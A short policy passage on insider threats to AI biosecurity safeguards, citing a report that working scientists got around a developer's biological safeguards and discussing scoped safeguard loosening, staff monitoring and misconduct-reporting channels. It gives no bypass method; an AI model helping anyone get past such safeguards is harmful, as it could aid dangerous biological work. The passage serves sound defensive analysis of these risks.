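Insiders are a harder problem because their credentials are real. Even qualified professionals may not respect a safeguard. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, though it did not assert that they intended harm. Governments have the same difficulty with dangerous pathogens, which is why US laboratories must assess and monitor staff who work with Tier 1 agents. OpenAI has insider controls for a similar reason, but it relies on customers to apply them.

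A developer can limit the damage by loosening safeguards only for the approved project and continuing to block openly harmful requests from everyone. That would stop an insider who strays far from the project, but not one whose harmful work closely resembles it, because neither the questions nor the credentials would look wrong. Colleagues in the same laboratory might notice first, and OpenAI asks customers to have channels for reporting misconduct, such as anonymous ones.
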